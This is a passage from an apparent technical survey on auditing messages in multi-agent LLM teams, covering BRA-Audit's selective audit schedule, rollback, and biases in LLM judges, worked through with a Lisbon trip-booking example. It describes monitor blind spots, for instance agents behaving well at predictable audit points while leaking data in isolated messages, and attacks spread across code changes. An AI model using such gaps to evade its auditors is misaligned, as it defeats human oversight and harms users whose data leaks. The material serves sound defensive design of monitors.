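*PrefixGuard* provides some evidence of how often successful runs break rules. The researchers checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as refunding only to an approved payment method. Of the 265 successful runs, 21 broke at least one rule, as did 19 of the 94 failed runs. A perfect predictor of failure would therefore have missed 21 of the 40 runs with violations, and 75 of the 94 runs it flagged would have broken none of these rules.

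An auditor that checks whether agents violate principles needs labels that mark where each violation begins, whether or not the task succeeds. Felicia and colleagues provide such labels for their coding runs. Reviewers with security backgrounds checked the step at which each violation started, and they agreed closely on that step (Cohen's kappa 0.82).

Felicia and colleagues used these labels to measure how often the first alert for a detected violation came within three steps after the violation began. For their set of 847 text patterns, this happened 23% of the time, about the same as for alerts at random times. More than three-quarters of the patterns' alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. Recall doesn't reflect this problem, because an early false alarm still counts as a detection if the agent later commits a violation. There seems to be no similar dataset for fairness,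 manipulation or privacy in messages between agents.

### Violations that no single message shows

Some breaches build up gradually. One message to a hotel might give the traveler's name, another might ask for a room near the elevator, and a third might mention an appointment at a heart clinic. Each seems reasonable alone, but together they reveal a medical condition. An auditor that scores each message separately could pass all three. (The repetition check in the Sentinel experiment did look across messages, but it didn't consider what they meant.)

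More history alone may not solve this. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, cites an experiment by Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland on attacks spread across several code changes. A monitor that tracked suspicious links between changes did much better than monitors that only saw more of the history. Combined with other monitors, it cut the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%. For the hotel messages, the equivalent would be a running list of the personal details each recipient has received.

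Other breaches don't show up even in a complete transcript. If an assistant states a delivery address, the text may look identical whether the address belongs to this customer or another one. Xu proves that the balanced accuracy of any monitor that reads one transcript (its average accuracy on clean and violating runs) is at most

½ + ½ × TV

where TV measures how different clean and violating transcripts look, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). When TV is 0, even a perfect monitor can only guess.

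The remedy is to run the request again with one thing changed and compare the results. Older models did no better than chance when asked to imagine the second run, but did much better when given a real one and a rule for comparison. For example, to check whether the planner treats travelers of different nationalities equally, a tester could repeat a request and change only the nationality. This requires running the team twice, so it suits periodic testing better than live auditing.

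### How much history to read

An auditor that reads too little will miss contradictions between messages, but if it rereads everything at each check, the total it reads grows roughly with the square of the number of messages. If each of *n* messages has *m* tokens, checking every message along with all the messages before it means reading *m* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. For 50 messages of 200 tokens, that is 255,000. Reading only the latest five messages at each check would take 48,000.

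Much of the text in a failed run may be irrelevant to the failure. Baidya and colleagues had three language models rate the turns in failed runs from five benchmarks. Only 5% to 11% of turns were highly relevant to the failure, and the first of these came 59% to 84% of the way through the run, on average. The models rated the turns in hindsight, whereas a live auditor would not know which turns would matter.

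Direct evidence on whether history helps is mixed. In *PrefixGuard*, tracking the sequence of steps improved predictions on two benchmarks and worsened them on two others. The *AgentForesight* auditor reads the whole prefix, but it was trained on prompts of at most 8,192 tokens, so its results are weak evidence about runs with hundreds of messages.

*No Reset* (2026) tested agents that do tasks rather than audit them, so its results apply to auditors only by analogy. Every tested model did worse at a series of coding tasks when it kept up to 900,000 tokens of raw history. But on another benchmark, where the window was only 32,000 tokens, frequent summaries discarded useful information and cut accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points.

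A sensible first version gives the auditor the new message, the user's original request, the last few messages and the evidence behind any factual claim. It also includes a short list of earlier claims and commitments, with their sources. In the Lisbon example, one entry might read "free cancellation: stated by the researcher, not checked against the rate". If the planner wrote its itinerary 40 messages later, the auditor would still have a record that the claim needed checking. Nobody appears to have tested this setup on a message auditor, so a designer should compare it with the full prefix on labeled runs before relying on it.

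## Checking every message or only some

An auditor can save tokens by reading less history at each check or by running fewer checks. The number of checks can range from one for every message to a single reading of the whole run after the agents have finished.

### What each extreme costs

Judging every message takes at least one model call per message, and more if the auditor considers each criterion separately, as in *MASRubric*. A check can take more time and computation than the work it covers. *The Agent Knew* (2026) measured a monitor that reasons before it rates an agent's action. Each call took about 33 seconds on one high-end GPU, while the agents needed 6 to 30 seconds for their own turns. Even at its lowest, the monitor's computation was at least four times the agent's. The auditor also has more text to read as the run goes on, unless the designer limits it, and each extra check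 is another chance for a false alarm.

A single check at the end avoids most of this, but it comes too late to stop the booking agent from paying €540. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) compared the two schedules in a pipeline of agents that wrote reports, using the same automatic checks on numbers in both. Without checks, 60.7% of planted errors survived, compared with 58.4% with a check only at the end and 16.2% with a check after every handoff. The comparison understates what a final check can do, because no agent was left to correct the errors it found. A real system could send the report back, but then the agents would have to redo much of their work.

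*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this trade-off. Suppose that a run has *n* steps, each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a check costs as much as *c* steps. The system checks after every *k* steps and, if it finds an error, redoes all *k*. With independent errors and perfect checks, the expected cost, measured in steps, is

T(*k*) = (*n* / *k*) × (*k* + *c*) × (1 − ε)<sup>−*k*</sup>

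The table applies it to a run of 50 steps with a 2% error rate and a check that costs as much as four steps.

| When the system checks | Expected cost in steps |
|---|---|
| After every step | 255 |
| Every 5 steps | 100 |
| Every 10 steps | 86 |
| Every 25 steps | 96 |
| Only at the end | 148 |

If the system checks every step here, most of the work goes into checks, but if it checks only at the end, it has to do the entire run 2.7 times on average. If a check took only a tenth as much work as a step, checking every step would bring the total to the equivalent of 56 steps, which is close to the minimum. The case for skipping messages therefore applies to judgments that take a lot of compute, not to rules that take little. The formula assumes that a check takes the same amount of work however much text it covers, and that the system can undo any step.

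### How BRA-Audit chooses

In *BRA-Audit*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a simple algorithm, rather than a language model, to choose which messages to audit when a budget limits the number of auditor calls.

It starts by drawing the run as a graph. Each message is a node, as is each tool result or piece of retrieved evidence, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first. Each node then gets an exposure weight:

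weight = (rounds since the last audit of the agent that wrote it) × (1 + number of later nodes that depend on it)

A message counts for more if its author has gone unchecked for a long time or if much of the later work builds on it.

The algorithm next finds each node's unchecked context, which is the node itself and every earlier node that can reach it along the arrows without passing through an audited node. The node's exposure is the sum of the weights in that context. The algorithm picks the audit point that most reduces the total exposure of all nodes, recalculates, and picks again until it has used up the budget.

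Suppose the Lisbon trip is a chain of four messages, the budget allows one audit, and every agent was last audited one round ago.

| Message | Later messages | Weight | Exposure without an audit | Reduction in total if audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planner's request | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 2. Researcher's note | 2 | 3 | 4 + 3 = 7 | 14 |
| 3. Planner's itinerary | 1 | 2 | 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 | 9 |
| 4. Booking confirmation | 0 | 1 | 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 | 0 |

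Without an audit, the total exposure is 4 + 7 + 9 + 10 = 30. If the auditor checks the researcher's note, the itinerary and the confirmation no longer inherit the 7 points from the first two messages. The exposures become 4, 7, 2 and 3, for a total of 16. Every other choice leaves a higher total, so the algorithm selects the note, which happens to contain the false claim about cancellation.

That is luck, because the algorithm doesn't use the content of messages. It sets the audit points before a round begins, based on the graph so far. If the planner had gone three rounds without an audit, the weights would be 12, 3, 6 and 1, and the reductions 36, 30, 21 and 0. The algorithm would then audit the planner's harmless request. In neither case would it choose the itinerary, the message that triggers the payment, because the graph counts messages without accounting for the money at stake.

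The graph does handle shortcuts well. In the original story, the booking agent received the researcher's note as an attachment to the itinerary, which adds an arrow directly from message 2 to message 4. That arrow would bypass an audit of the itinerary, so the reduction from auditing there would fall from 9 to 2.

At each audit point, the auditor reads every message back to the previous audit point on each branch. A check at the researcher's note therefore covers the planner's request too. If the auditor finds nothing wrong, it trusts the note and does not reread it in later checks that round. This keeps each check short, but if the auditor misses an error in one check, it will trust the message containing that error in the next.

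In the final round, the algorithm must audit the agent that produces the final result, and that audit counts toward the budget. If the Lisbon trip were a final round with a budget of one, the only audit would go to the booking confirmation, after the payment. The designer would need a budget of two to check the note too.

### Undoing the damage

When the auditor finds a problem, BRA-Audit stops the affected messages from spreading and rolls back the work since the last trusted point. The agents redo that work, and the auditor checks it again before the run continues. If the auditor finds the problem while auditing the researcher's note, the agents redo at most two messages.

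A rollback has to restore the agents' contexts as well as the chat. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context and its environment, such as its files, to an earlier checkpoint. It also gives the agent information from the failed attempt.

Rolling back an agent doesn't reverse a payment it has made, and may cause a second one. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a restored agent may word its request slightly differently, so the server treats it as new. Security researchers have demonstrated a double payment this way. It is safer to ask the hotel or the payment service what has already gone through before trying again. It is better still to audit the payment instruction, whatever its exposure weight, before the payment is made.

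### What the experiments found

Wang and colleagues made 20% of the agents malicious, instructing them to make the task fail by injecting false claims, misleading evidence or corrupted results. They used three settings: coordination puzzles from AgentsNet, such as agreeing on a leader, for teams of 4 to 16 agents; 150 logic questions from BIG-Bench Hard (BBH); and a task in which agents develop research ideas together.

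They compared BRA-Audit with five other defenses:

- In *PeerGuard* (Fan and Li, 2025), agents check whether each other's reasoning supports the answer. Fan and Li designed it to detect backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an answer chosen by an attacker.
- AuditAgent audits each round. Wang and colleagues adapted it from a method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which compares agents' reasoning only at the points where it diverges.
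- GuardAgent turns safety requirements into checks that a program can run.
- *TrinityGuard* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assigns a fixed monitor to each type of risk.
- In multi-agent debate, the agents criticize each other's answers over several rounds.

The table gives each score, with the total tokens used in parentheses.

| Method | AgentsNet | BBH | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.816 (26.7K) | 92.0% (5.4K) | 0.897 (23.0K) |
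| Attack, no defense | 0.441 (39.5K) | 39.3% (6.8K) | 0.377 (29.1K) |
| GuardAgent | 0.574 (42.8K) | 52.0% (7.3K) | 0.588 (30.8K) |
| AuditAgent | 0.714 (48.4K) | 80.7% (7.5K) | 0.730 (32.4K) |
| TrinityGuard | 0.763 (55.0K) | 86.0% (8.3K) | 0.808 (37.9K) |
| BRA-Audit | 0.821 (54.5K) | 86.0% (8.2K) | 0.902 (38.5K) |
| PeerGuard | 0.836 (65.8K) | 88.7% (10.1K) | 0.908 (47.3K) |
| Multi-agent debate | 0.866 (76.1K) | 93.3% (13.8K) | 0.925 (60.5K) |

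BRA-Audit brought scores close to those of teams without an attacker. PeerGuard and debate did slightly better, but BRA-Audit used 17% to 41% fewer tokens. Its lead over TrinityGuard is less consistent, since on BBH the two tied and used almost the same number of tokens.

Wang and colleagues then varied the audit ratio, the share of candidate messages that the auditor could check. To count false positives, they also ran the auditor on teams with no malicious agents.

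| Audit ratio | BBH accuracy | BBH tokens | BBH false positives | Research score | Research tokens | Research false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 76.0% | 6.9K | 0% | 0.757 | 33.2K | 0% |
| 0.4 | 86.0% | 8.2K | 4.67% | 0.902 | 38.5K | 6.00% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 9.6K | Not reported | 0.906 | 42.9K | Not reported |
| 1.0 | 89.3% | 11.3K | 12% | 0.897 | 46.8K | 16% |

Auditing 40% of the candidates worked almost as well as auditing all of them. On BBH, it produced five fewer correct answers out of 150 and used 28% fewer tokens. On the research task, it performed just as well with 18% fewer tokens. Auditing only 20% reduced accuracy too much to justify the savings, which were smaller than one might expect because errors spread further before they were caught. Redoing work on BBH took 2.8K tokens with 20% auditing, compared with 0.9K with full auditing.

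False positives fell by more than half when the ratio dropped from 1.0 to 0.4. The smaller number of checks alone can explain this, even if the individual verdicts were no more accurate. If each check had the same independent chance of a false alarm, cutting the checks to 40% would lower the rates from 12% and 16% to about 5% and 7%.

Auditing at all also improved results more than choosing the audit points carefully did. With the same 40% budget, random audit points raised BBH accuracy from 39.3% to 82.0%, and the algorithm added another four points. On the research task, random points raised the score from 0.377 to 0.821, and the algorithm brought it to 0.902. The time since the last audit was the more useful of the two parts of the weight. Removing it lowered the AgentsNet score from 0.821 to 0.758, while removing the count of later nodes lowered it to 0.793.

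The best share of messages to check probably differs between systems. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a statistical model to find the faulty step in failed runs. For a team with a central orchestrator, observing 10% of the stages worked as well as observing all of them, but chains of tool calls needed wider coverage. In a third dataset, hiding the outputs of either of two agents improved the diagnosis.

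### What selective checking misses

All these scores measure whether the team completed its task. Suppose the researcher leaks the traveler's passport number to an outside vendor in a message that nothing else depends on. The message has no later nodes in BRA-Audit's graph to inherit the weight, so auditing it reduces the total exposure by zero, however long the researcher has gone unaudited. Auditing another message will not cover it either, because the auditor only reads back along the arrows from an audit point. By design, the method therefore misses isolated violations that do not affect the task, including many breaches of privacy, fairness and basic respect.

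The fixed monitors in TrinityGuard do not have this blind spot. The system covers 20 types of risk: eight involving a single agent, such as leaking private data; six involving communication, such as posing as another agent; and six involving the whole team. Each risk has its own monitor, and all the monitors follow the live stream of messages and tool calls in parallel. If every monitor made one model call per message, the four messages of the Lisbon trip would take 80 calls. The system raises alerts but doesn't act on them. Its designers leave the accuracy of its language-model judge to future work, so the monitors may still fail to recognize the leak.

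Another option is to select messages by what they do. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) uses rules to decide which of an agent's actions a language model should inspect. Some rules look for a sequence of actions, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. A language model revised the rules and the auditor's prompt based on mistakes on training runs.

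| | Every action audited | Selected actions audited |
|---|---|---|
| Audits per run | 8.15 | 2.33 |
| Tokens per run | 47.8K | 14.6K |
| Unsafe runs detected | 81.5% | 72.8% |
| Safe runs flagged | 11.8% | 5.9% |

Only full auditing caught ten of the unsafe runs. In five of these, the rules had skipped the decisive action. One was a software upgrade, and two were browser clicks that the log recorded by number, without the text of the button. (Both detection rates also get help from an odd source. The model provider's safety filter sometimes refused to process a trace, and Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as a flag. Ignoring refusals could lower the rates to as little as 64.2% and 55.6%.)

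The trigger also has to suit the violation. *Stop Wasting Your Tokens* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervising agent that runs only when a program detects an explicit error, repetitive behavior or an overly long tool result. This cut token use by about 30% on a benchmark of general tasks without lowering the success rate. But these triggers would miss the researcher's note about the Aurora, because it is short, appears once and causes no error message.

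Sparse checks can also come too late. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measured the "harm window", which runs from an agent's first commitment to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's goal. The median window was ten messages when a user split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and two when the attack came through a tool result. An auditor that checks every fifth message would always get a chance to act within a ten-message window, but only 40% of the time within a two-message one.

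### Receiving everything, judging some of it

A broadcast auditor receives every message, so it is well placed to maintain BRA-Audit's graph and run lightweight checks on all the traffic. It doesn't have to run a compute-heavy judgment on each message. But BRA-Audit delays later work until an audit is complete, so a broadcast auditor that uses it needs a coordinator that can pause the agents.

The stakes can settle which messages always deserve a full check. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) models an agent that may inherit an error from its input or make one of its own. Checking the input is worthwhile if

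cost of the check ≤ λ × (1 − *g*) × μ × ρ

where λ is the loss from a bad result, *g* is the chance that the agent makes its own error, μ is the chance that the input is wrong, and ρ is the share of wrong inputs that the check catches. Suppose that 1% of itineraries are wrong, the check catches 80% of those, and the booking agent makes its own mistake 5% of the time. With €540 at stake, the check is worth up to €4.10, far more than a typical model call costs. For a message that could waste only ten cents of work, it is worth less than a tenth of a cent.

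Principles unrelated to task success need their own triggers. In *MAS-Guard* (2026), each specialized checker specifies which kinds of event it applies to, and the system calls it only for those. A privacy checker could run on every message that leaves the team but not on the planner's notes to the researcher. For the trip, this would cover the message with the passport number and add a few calls.

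The designer should also reserve part of the budget for messages chosen at random. A 10% sample will miss most isolated violations, but it shows roughly how common they are among the messages that the other rules skip. Random checks are also harder to evade. An agent that could work out BRA-Audit's schedule might behave well at the audit points and leak data in messages that nothing depends on. Wang and colleagues told their malicious agents to make the task fail, so the experiments do not show how well the method works against an agent that tries to avoid the auditor.

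## How the judge's verdict can go wrong, and what helps

Suppose the auditor reads the researcher's note about the Hotel Aurora with only the planner's question for context, and gives its claim about free cancellation a low score for accuracy. In a second check, it reads the same note along with three messages in which other agents call the Aurora a safe choice because the traveler can cancel. The score should stay the same, because none of those agents has looked at the hotel page and their messages add no new evidence about the hotel.

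### One answer, rated twice

*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether judges meet this standard. An agent answered a question in one to three sentences, read responses from six named "people", and answered again. Either all six responses were correct, all six gave the same wrong answer, or they split three and three. Judges then rated the truthfulness of the agent's final answer from 1 to 5, once "blind", with only the question and the answer, and once "informed", with the six responses as well. The answer was identical both times, so any systematic difference in the ratings had to come from the judge.

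The six responses stand in for peer context, the other agents' messages that a judge may see alongside the one it is rating. The 1,500 questions came equally from three benchmarks: TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and ARC-Challenge (science). Four small open models served as both agents and judges, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini also judged the TruthfulQA answers.

Seeing peers' responses changed the agents' own answers. A separate classifier estimated how strongly each final answer supported the wrong claim. On TruthfulQA, its estimate averaged 14.2% when agents answered again without peers, 9.0% after they saw six correct peer responses and 32.6% after six wrong ones. When all the peers were wrong, giving one of them a title such as "team leader" raised the estimate from 25.5% to 39.7%.

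A plain comparison of average ratings would therefore mix two effects, the change in the answers and the judges' reaction to the peers. Guerra and colleagues separated them with a statistical model. In slightly simplified notation, judge *j*'s rating of answer *i* depends on

μ = *a*<sub>j</sub>(θ<sub>i</sub> − *b*<sub>j</sub>) + γ<sub>j</sub>*d*<sub>i</sub>

θ<sub>i</sub> is the quality of the answer, *b*<sub>j</sub> is the judge's severity, and *a*<sub>j</sub> is how sharply the judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones. A higher μ makes a higher rating more likely. The last term applies only to informed ratings. Its *d*<sub>i</sub> is +1 if all the peers were correct, 0 if they were split and −1 if all were wrong, so γ<sub>j</sub> measures how far the judge's ratings shift with the peers' correctness.

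The model works in log-odds, so a shift of γ multiplies the odds of a high rating by *e*<sup>γ</sup>. For Mistral-7B, γ was 0.637, so six correct peers multiplied the odds by about 1.9 and six wrong ones divided them by the same factor. The table converts each judge's shift into probabilities for an answer with a 50% chance of a rating of 4 or 5 in the blind condition.

| Judge | γ on TruthfulQA | Chance of a 4 or 5 beside six correct responses | Chance beside six wrong responses |
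|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | +0.637 | 65% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.008 | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | −0.096 | 48% | 52% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.172 | 46% | 54% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.237 | 44% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.327 | 42% | 58% |

(The two OpenAI judges come from separate fits of the model, so small differences between them and the others mean little.)

Four of the six judges shifted in the opposite direction from Mistral, rating the same answer higher beside wrong responses than beside correct ones. Perhaps a decent answer looks better next to six bad ones. Some agents had also adopted the wrong claim, so these judges may instead have given credit to answers that agreed with the group. The model can't separate these explanations because it doesn't record whether the answer agreed with the peers. It also wouldn't detect a judge that gave higher scores whenever it saw any discussion.

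A judge's shift can vary between benchmarks, so a designer also cannot measure it once and subtract it. Qwen's shift was almost zero on TruthfulQA, but +0.26 on MMLU-Pro and +0.46 on ARC-Challenge.

The judges also disagreed when they rated blind. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among raters as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The four open judges had an alpha of 0.235, which means they disagreed about three-quarters as much as raters who scored at random. Replacing one of these models with another would have produced a substantially different auditor.

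The experiment does not closely resemble a working team of agents. The peers were simulated and gave one-line opinions, the open judges were small, and all the questions had known answers. The shifts for the two OpenAI models were modest but not zero. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with the strongest current models or with principles such as fairness.

### What the auditor needs to see

An auditor can't avoid the problem by always judging messages without their context. It can't interpret "Yes, go with the second one" without the messages before it, and if it sees only the planner's itinerary, it can't tell that the itinerary contradicts an earlier note. The messages that explain what an agent meant often also contain the other agents' opinions.

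Separating the kinds of context eases the dilemma a little. The planner's question shows what the researcher's note is about, and the hotel page shows whether the note is true. A planner's reply such as "Great find, fully refundable!" does neither. The auditor needs that reply to judge whether the planner checked the claim, but not to judge whether the claim is accurate. The context the auditor should see therefore depends on the criterion, which is another reason to score criteria separately.

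Earlier verdicts are the easiest context to leave out. In a system that returns messages for revision, the auditor may see a revised message along with the score it gave the first version. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) tested how an earlier score affects a judge, using eight judges and 20 fixed texts. The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and reported a previous score, which was actually a random number below the pass mark.

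Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in this condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, and their pass rates dropped by 22 and 14 percentage points. For some judges the effect was tiny, and it was weaker for code reviews than for summaries, factual answers or creative writing. GPT-4.1's scores depended mainly on whether a failing score was present and much less on its value. Since every previous score was a fail, the experiment doesn't show whether a high one would make a judge more lenient.

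Kapetanovic and colleagues also tried asking the judge for step-by-step reasoning and telling it to disregard the earlier score, but neither reduced the overall effect in the case they tested. In a separate classification task with real company data, an incorrect earlier label changed about 10% of correct judgments to match it. The safest approach is to keep old scores in the log and out of the auditor's prompt. If the auditor needs to check a revised message against the original objection, the prompt can state the objection as a question ("Do the cancellation terms match this rate?") without saying that the last version failed.

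### Which biases matter for single messages

Much of the research on judge bias is about judges choosing between two answers. Position bias, the tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt, matters mainly in these comparisons and little when an auditor scores one message at a time. Other biases also affect single-message scoring, to varying degrees.

Early studies found that judges favored longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found almost no such preference in 21 more recent judges, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the judge's choice for every judge. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) found a clear preference in three of five judges when one answer was an expanded version of the other. Those three had bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where positive values favor the longer answer. Claude slightly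 favored the shorter answer (−0.12), and GPT-4o was nearly neutral.

The two results are compatible, because a judge can pick the padded version of an answer over the original even if length barely predicts its choices among ordinary answers. Both studies had judges compare pairs of answers, so neither shows how length affects the score of a single message. A designer can test this by having the auditor score short and padded versions of a few dozen messages.

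Authority is more of a concern because messages between agents usually carry the sender's name and role. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached source labels to answers and found that judges favored those labeled as coming from an expert, then a human, then a language model, and finally an unknown source. On one set of questions, such labels shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 4–7%. This test also used pairs, but an auditor that scored messages one at a time would see the labels too.

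In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven judges score single answers from 1 to 10, with and without superficial changes such as a different stated source or a note about other people's opinions. Unfavorable cues lowered scores considerably, while favorable ones generally had less effect. This suggests that a colleague's criticism may be more likely to make an auditor raise a false alarm than a colleague's praise is to make it miss a violation.

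When the auditor scores accuracy, the system can replace the sender's role, such as "team leader", with a neutral label like "agent 2". It has to keep the role when the criterion depends on it, for example when the auditor checks whether the sender has permission to approve a payment.

Self-preference persists even when each criterion has a clear right answer. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) gave 12 judges yes/no criteria that a program could verify. They measured how often each judge marked a failed criterion as satisfied, then divided the judge's error rate on its own outputs by its error rate on outputs from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

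On a test of simple instructions, such as "use no commas", the ratios ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were clearly above 1. Most judges showed the bias more clearly on programming problems, where Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 1.8 and GPT-5's was 20. GPT-5's ratio is less alarming than it looks, because GPT-5 gave the right verdict 97% of the time. The bias probably arises because a model that misunderstands a problem writes a faulty program and then, as a judge, misses the fault for the same reason. An auditor would have the same weakness if it ran on the same model as the researcher and both misread the hotel's conditions.

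Hiding the author's name does not solve this. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested eight judges on medical answers, and each ranked its own answer more favorably than outside judges ranked it. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%, where one might have expected an increase. The preference seems to depend on the text itself. A designer therefore needs a different model for the auditor, and not just anonymous messages. (Self-preference does not explain the peer-context results. When Guerra and colleagues removed all ratings of answers from a judge's own model family, no judge's shift changed direction.)

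Judges can also reward polish and overlook substance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a code library that contained real passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive. Another program reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it, and the judge gave it 4 for robustness where a human expert gave 1. In a contract review, the judge made the opposite mistake, failing an agent for not flagging a stray semicolon even though it had correctly flagged an illegal three-year term.

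The researcher's note resembles the passwords case. It is short, clear and specific, and it answers the planner's question, but its one error will cost €540. A judge given a general instruction to rate the message's quality would tend to score it highly.

### When a judge disagrees with itself

A judge can give the same message different scores on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges rate each response ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from the judge's most frequent score. Most scores were also close to the top of the scale, where a difference of one point can change a response's rank. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement between three runs of the same judge on open-ended chat answers had an alpha between 0.265 and 0.563, below the target of 0.8. Even the most consistent judge gave the same verdict in all three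 runs only 61.3% of the time.

Factual checks can be much steadier. In *ListQA* (2026), a judge scored lists of facts five times each, and 86% to 90% of them received the same score every time. Scores on narrow criteria such as "does the price match the page?" should therefore vary less than ratings of helpfulness or tone, though the studies used different judges.

Setting the judge's temperature, which controls randomness in a model's output, to zero reduces the variation in its verdicts but doesn't remove it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found this with two small OpenAI models that chose between pairs of answers. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning also reversed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

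If a message's score is close to the threshold, these fluctuations decide whether the auditor flags it. The usual remedy is to run the check several times and take a majority vote. Suppose the auditor flags the note about the Aurora in 80% of runs. If the runs are independent, a majority of five will flag it 94% of the time. But if the auditor tends to misread the hotel's conditions and flags the note in only 30% of runs, a majority of five will flag it just 16% of the time, so the extra runs make the outcome worse.

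*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, also concluded that "replication sharpens a biased estimate". Norman and colleagues found an extreme example in Qwen 3 8B, which was almost perfectly consistent across repeated runs (0.992) but had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges. Repeated runs are therefore worth the tokens only for scores near the threshold, and only if the auditor is right more often than not on that kind of message.

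### Changing what the judge sees and writes

To address the influence of peer context, Guerra and colleagues propose that a judge first rate the answer blind, then report whether the interaction changes the rating. They did not test this, and their only support for it is their finding that context changes ratings. The blind ratings in their experiment were still made with the question included. An auditor's blind check could likewise include the planner's question and the hotel page but leave out the other agents' comments.

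The anchoring results suggest that seeing the blind score may pull the auditor's second score toward it. The two checks should therefore be separate calls, with a program to compare the results. If the scores differ, the auditor should point to the message that justifies the change. A message showing that the planner has since confirmed the terms with the hotel would justify a higher score, but agreement between two agents would not. Running the checks separately doubles the number of calls, so it makes most sense for messages that can trigger a payment or something else that is hard to undo.

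There is better evidence for giving the judge reference facts. To validate the ratings, Guerra and colleagues also had the four open judges rate answers that the benchmarks listed as correct or wrong, each with and without the correct answer in the prompt.

| | Without the correct answer in the prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
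| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

Without the reference, an auditor that flagged every answer rated 3 or below would have wrongly flagged 27% of correct answers. The statistical model passed all the usual checks for a stable fit, but those checks could not reveal this problem because they test the calculation, not whether the ratings are accurate.

The improvement overstates what an auditor could expect. The correct answer the judges rated was identical to their reference, so they mostly had to notice that two texts matched. The Lisbon auditor would have to find the terms for one rate on a long hotel page and compare them with the researcher's paraphrase. Still, *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also recommends a reference answer that deserves full marks, after finding that small changes to a prompt, such as reordering the score descriptions, could shift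 the results. Principles such as fairness have no answer key, so the closest substitute would be a few example messages that people have already judged.

Another remedy is to ask the judge for its reasons before its score. A language model writes one token at a time, so if it gives the score first, it can only use the explanation to justify that score. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports six rounds of attempts to align a judge's code-quality scores with reference scores for 54 code directories. Four rounds of clearer definitions, score caps and verification steps brought no overall improvement. The last round only moved the reasons before the score. Exact matches rose from 42.6% to 51.9%, and the average error fell from 0.72 to 0.57 points.

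Those percentages correspond to 23 and 28 directories, and the original prompt had already matched 25. Only 15 of the reference scores came from people, and a model calibrated to those scores produced the rest. So the gain is real but small, and it may not carry over to messages. The change adds no work if the auditor already writes an explanation, which is reason enough to adopt it.

The judge's written reasons don't reliably show how it decided. In *The Silent Judge*, labels such as "expert" shifted the verdicts, but the explanations never mentioned them. A reviewer who reads the auditor's reasons can catch a factual mistake, but probably won't learn whether the sender's title affected the score.

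If the judge is an open model, a monitor can instead look for bias in its internal activations. Xu and colleagues found that superficial cues moved these activations in consistent directions. A simple classifier based on those directions predicted which judgments the cues would degrade, with an AUROC of 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen. A text-based classifier scored about 0.63.

### Checks that overrule the judge

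Some criteria don't need a judge's opinion. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes a system in which models proposed changes to a prompt and another model reviewed them. The system applied a change only if

*M* ∧ *T* = 1

where *M* is 1 if the change passed every mechanical check and *T* is 1 if the reviewing model approved. A mechanical rejection was final, however good the change looked to the reviewer. A mechanical pass settled nothing, because the reviewer could still reject the change. Over roughly 50 rounds, the checks and the tests that followed them blocked or reversed 13 changes. Three of those would have told an agent to read files or run commands, and six had made results worse.

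In the Lisbon case, a program could flag any price that didn't match the hotel page, regardless of the auditor's verdict. But a matching price should not clear the note, because the note's false claim is about cancellation. Felicia and colleagues' cascade missed violations partly because its rules could clear steps as well as flag them.

A faulty check also does more harm when its result is final. One check in the contract system required at least half of the words in an agent's quotation and the reference passage to overlap, so it failed correct quotations that left out boilerplate. A check should overrule the auditor only when its result is hard to dispute, as with an exact price or a list of approved payment accounts. A looser check is better used as evidence for the judge.

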